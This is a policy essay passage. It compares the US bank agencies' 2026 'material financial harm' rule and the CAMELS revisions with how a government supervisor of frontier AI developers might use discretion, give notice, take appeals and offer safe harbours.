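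The rule defines financial harm as losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS components except management. Poor management counts only if it damages, or can be expected to damage, one of the other five or the insurance fund.

An examiner who sees weak management but cannot make that connection may still offer an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. The examiner may not demand a plan, track whether the bank acts on the advice, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has rejected it several times. The facts behind the observation can still affect the bank's grade, so examiners keep some indirect influence.

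Banks wanted more certainty, and commenters asked the agencies for a list of prudent practices, a minimum probability for "likely", a threshold in dollars or capital for "material" and a time limit within which the harm had to be likely. The agencies refused all these requests, arguing that predictions about a bank's future depend on the facts of each case and that numbers would give a false sense of precision. Examiners must instead rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and treat smaller harms as material at riskier banks.

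A bank now has much better notice of which criticisms it can ignore, but only slightly better notice of which practices will get it into trouble. Still, a regulation is more stable than an agency's internal policy, because a later administration would need another public rulemaking to change it.

### What the critics feared

The agencies received 36 comments. Some supporters said that examiners' demands had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private conversations with individual banks. One complained that a large share of findings had nothing to do with financial risk. The OCC expects the rule to reduce the number of MRAs and save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year.

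Critics objected that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it, and that the test would miss dangers that are improbable but severe. The agencies replied that an MRA requires a lower probability than an enforcement order. As an example, they said that in 2022 examiners could reasonably have foreseen much higher interest rates and issued an MRA to any bank vulnerable to them, such as Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). This is a fair answer for dangers that examiners can already identify, but it is less convincing for weak management, which may make a bank vulnerable to a danger that nobody has identified yet.

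Other commenters said that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered that nobody had demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience. The research on bank grades does not settle which side is right.

One fear among commenters was that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of their controls, which is essentially the multitask problem. The agencies responded in the Federal Register that they expect banks to operate prudently, which restates the aim without explaining why banks would pursue it.

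The part of the definition that protects the insurance fund partly covers improbable dangers. The agencies give the example of a bank without proper backup funding, which may be in no financial difficulty today but is more likely to fail in a crisis and cost the fund money. The test requires only that the practice be likely to create a material risk of loss, so the loss itself may be improbable.

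### The management grade

On December 4, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the joint body of US bank regulators, finalized the first comprehensive revision in 30 years of CAMELS, the system for rating banks. According to FFIEC (2026), the new system keeps the basic structure but focuses ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The council can only recommend the revision, which its member agencies have yet to adopt. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly and will use the existing ratings until it adopts new ones, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

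FFIEC (2026), the version that the council put out for comment in May, would end the special weight on management. It would also generally let examiners give management a rating of 3 or worse only if poor risk management resulted in material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable financial reports, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of the law. Examiners would no longer consider how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, so a bank would face milder consequences for ignoring an informal criticism.

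The May text could have prevented SVB's management downgrade in August 2022, because it would have required examiners to identify a material financial risk that, by their own account, they had not recognized. Clifford Rossi, a finance professor and former bank risk manager, argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that less scrutiny of management would leave regulators blind to clear signs of future problems.

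The council acknowledged part of this danger, writing that managers might neglect practices that do not affect their grades and that the bank might later pay more to fix the resulting problems. It expected these costs to be modest. Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) reports one commenter's objection that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could replace examiners' judgment about the future.

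The reform may not even give banks the certainty they wanted. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that "material financial risk" was ambiguous. Examiners used to decide how much management mattered. Under the new approach they would decide what is material, and a strict examiner and a lenient one could disagree about that too.

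Better ratings will not show whether the reforms work. The Federal Reserve had already revised its separate rating system for large banks. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. That rise could reflect better management or an easier test.

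### Arbitrary power or necessary judgment?

The reformers' case is partly about fairness. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wanted an even narrower management grade because the current one counts risks that other components already measure, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. A bank with one bad loan portfolio can lose marks for both its assets and its management. That complaint is reasonable, but regulators could address it by grading management on separate evidence instead of making the grade depend on financial harm.

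Reformers also fear political misuse of discretion. They accuse examiners of "debanking", or pressing banks to drop lawful customers whom officials dislike. In 2022 and 2023, for example, the FDIC wrote to individual banks asking them to pause activities involving crypto-assets. The crypto industry saw this as a ban imposed without public rulemaking. An official could answer that the risks were new and that a rule would have taken years. Outsiders could not judge between these explanations at the time because the letters were confidential.

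An AI supervisor could misuse its discretion in the same way. It might find fault with the safety work of a developer whose chatbot had embarrassed a minister, or hold back a release to help a competitor. Since nobody can measure the safety work, a political motive would be easy to hide.

Defenders of discretion reply that rules alone are not enough. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, although critical of secrecy, see supervision as a way to manage the risk that remains despite banks' own efforts and written rules. Tarullo adds that regulators want to limit the risk that a bank will fail but cannot measure it directly, so they set limits on substitutes such as capital. A bank can satisfy those limits while taking more risk than they were meant to allow, so someone has to notice when this happens and decide what to do.

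Tarullo accepts that discretion needs a guiding principle, which Congress and the agencies have never supplied. The rules on capital and liquidity already reflect a choice between more lending and fewer bank failures. Tarullo thinks supervisors should preserve that choice and act when a bank's conduct undermines it. This would make supervision more predictable, because an examiner could not demand more safety simply out of personal caution.

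An AI supervisor could not yet follow this principle, because few legislatures have decided how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. Without such a decision, examiners would set the acceptable level themselves, one developer at a time. Legislatures could at least specify by statute which harms matter most and whether the supervisor should weigh them against the benefits of faster release.

Narrower tests also protect against only one kind of political misuse. They make it harder for an administration to harass a firm but easier for it to leave a favoured firm alone, because an official who wants to overlook a danger can say that it is not material.

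### The same test for AI

Suppose Congress copied the bank rule into an AI law. A developer closes an anomaly report without explaining the anomaly, which creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $100 billion within a year. The expected loss is $100 million, but the supervisor could not issue an order because the accident is not likely. Another careless practice has a 60% chance of costing $20 million. Its expected loss is $12 million, yet the supervisor could issue an order against it if $20 million counted as material.

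The bank rule lets examiners consider several practices together, but this would not help much. If the developer closed 100 such anomalies and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be about 10%. The expected cost would be $10 billion, but a court might still find that harm was not likely.

The test also counts harm to the wrong party for AI. It protects the bank and its insurance fund, but most of the damage from an AI accident could fall on people who had no dealings with the developer, while the developer's finances might remain intact.

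The bank rule's treatment of process would be an even greater problem. When serious accidents are rare, a supervisor mostly sees how people work, such as whether engineers test their explanations and whether managers let them finish. Under the rule, most criticism of this kind would become an observation, so a developer told every year that it was closing anomalies too quickly could decline to change each time. Developers would get almost no reward for unmeasured effort unless the observations counted towards a grade with real consequences.

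An AI law could instead adapt the wording that protects the insurance fund and forbid imprudent practices that are likely to create a material risk of severe public harm. The supervisor would then have to show that the danger was real, but not that an accident was probable. Nuclear regulators can act predictably on even smaller risks, but only because engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail. For AI, the supervisor would still have to judge the size of the risk.

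"Generally accepted standards" would also mean less in an industry with about six leading firms. If all of them close anomaly investigations within a day, a developer could argue that doing so is the accepted standard. The bank agencies reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, and an AI supervisor would need the same power.

### A direction before a penalty

A supervisor can reduce the problem of notice by telling the developer what to do before punishing it. The supervisor might order 600 more test runs and a written explanation from an engineer outside the project, with a deadline. The developer then knows what the law requires. If it disobeys, a court can verify that it did not carry out the runs, although no court could have measured how carefully it originally investigated. This fits the reasoning in *General Electric*, where the company objected to being punished without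 warning.

The bank rule uses this method less than it could. Banks must act on an MRA, but the agencies state that failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. An AI law could make it an offence to disobey a specific written direction.

A developer could still wait until the supervisor noticed the problem. Suppose a proper investigation costs 10 and the supervisor discovers one neglected anomaly in five. If the only consequence is having to do the investigation later, neglect has an expected cost of 2, and the developer saves 8. To remove that saving, each discovery must cost the developer at least another 40. The extra cost has to come from a consequence for past conduct, such as a lower grade that brings higher fees and slower approvals. Courts generally require less notice for closer scrutiny than for a fine, though a long delay to a release could harm a developer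 as much as a large fine.

### Reasons and appeals

Even when EU judges cannot easily check a supervisor's conclusion, they can review how the supervisor reached it without deciding whether they would have concluded the same. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that authorities with wide discretion must examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the people affected and give adequate reasons. In a 2023 case about a French bank, it overturned a lower court's ruling that had replaced the European Central Bank's assessment of risk with the lower court's own. The same principles apply to the AI Office's decisions because the office is part of the European Commission.

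Written reasons would help a developer even if it never went to court. The OCC and FDIC require examiners to explain the basis for an MRA, and under the May version of CAMELS they would also have to justify using any factor not on the official list. If an examiner writes that engineers reran a test only 20 times to look for a fault that appears once in 200 runs, the developer can check the claim and respond to it, which it could not do if the examiner wrote only that the team seemed complacent.

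Written reasons can mislead, however, because an examiner who decided on instinct may write down the evidence that sounds best in a report. Requiring reasons only for harsh decisions also makes leniency the easier choice, as it was when SVB's examiners put off their downgrade. An AI supervisor should therefore have to explain favorable findings about safety work as fully as unfavorable ones. Tarullo warns that attempts to systematize supervision can discourage examiners from using the judgment that justifies having them, so supervisors should have to write a short explanation rather than fill in a long form.

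Appeals have a similar bias, because a developer will challenge only the decisions that hurt it. Suppose examiners are too harsh in 10 cases and too lenient in 10. If appeals correct half the harsh mistakes, five of those remain, alongside all 10 lenient ones. Examiners who dislike losing appeals may also become more lenient. Re-examining randomly chosen files could catch both kinds of mistake.

US bank agencies have had to offer internal appeals since 1994. Julie Andersen Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) found that banks rarely used them and seldom won. Banks may fear that an examiner will hold an appeal against them, and an AI developer that expects to deal with the same few officials for years would have a similar fear. The FDIC published new guidelines on appeals in January 2026, and the OCC proposed changes to its own process in February. Panels reviewing AI appeals should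 include engineers who do not report to the supervisor's management, since lawyers alone could judge whether the supervisor followed procedure but not whether its investigation was technically sound.

### Published cases and safe harbours

Published decisions can gradually turn a vague standard into something closer to a rule. US bank agencies already publish some appeal decisions without naming the bank. Morgan Lewis reports that some commenters on the CAMELS proposal wanted the agencies to go further and release banks' overall grades after 90 or 180 days.

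Removing the developer's name would hide little in an industry with six developers. An AI supervisor could instead publish invented cases based on several real ones, with its verdict and reasons. One might describe engineers who stopped investigating a false report of success after 20 clean runs, and explain why this was inadequate and what would have been enough. Such cases would give developers far better notice than the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models does. But developers might learn to imitate the good examples, so the supervisor would need to change the cases often and avoid presenting them as a checklist.

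A safe harbour offers more certainty, because a firm that meets its conditions knows it will not face a penalty. The OCC and FDIC rejected a commenter's proposal for one. The EU's AI Act contains a partial version that lets developers rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their obligations. If a safe harbour depends on running listed tests, it brings back the multitask problem.

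Under a better design, a developer that promptly disclosed an anomaly and followed its own written plan for investigating it would not be fined if the supervisor later found the work inadequate. The supervisor could still order more tests or delay the release. Protection from fines would encourage candour and meet the main requirement of fair notice. A developer could exploit it by writing an undemanding plan, so the supervisor should have to approve the plan first.

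### Limits on how far judgment can move a grade

A law can also limit how much depends on any one opinion. The European Central Bank restricts how far its supervisors can move a bank's score, and studies of US bank grades offer some statistical support for moderate limits. In the multitask example, halving the reward that depends on an accurate supervisor's judgment preserves two thirds of the benefit of having a supervisor, or three quarters if the regulator also weakens the metric.

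The limit should apply to the consequences of a judgment and leave the examiner free to investigate anything. The limit also needs a starting point that does not depend on evaluation scores. One option is to rate every developer "satisfactory" at first and let an examiner move the rating one level in either direction. For a larger change, a second team would have to study the same evidence separately and agree. That takes time, so the law would also have to allow a short emergency hold on a release. Written reasons would be due within days, and the hold would end automatically unless the second team agreed to extend it.
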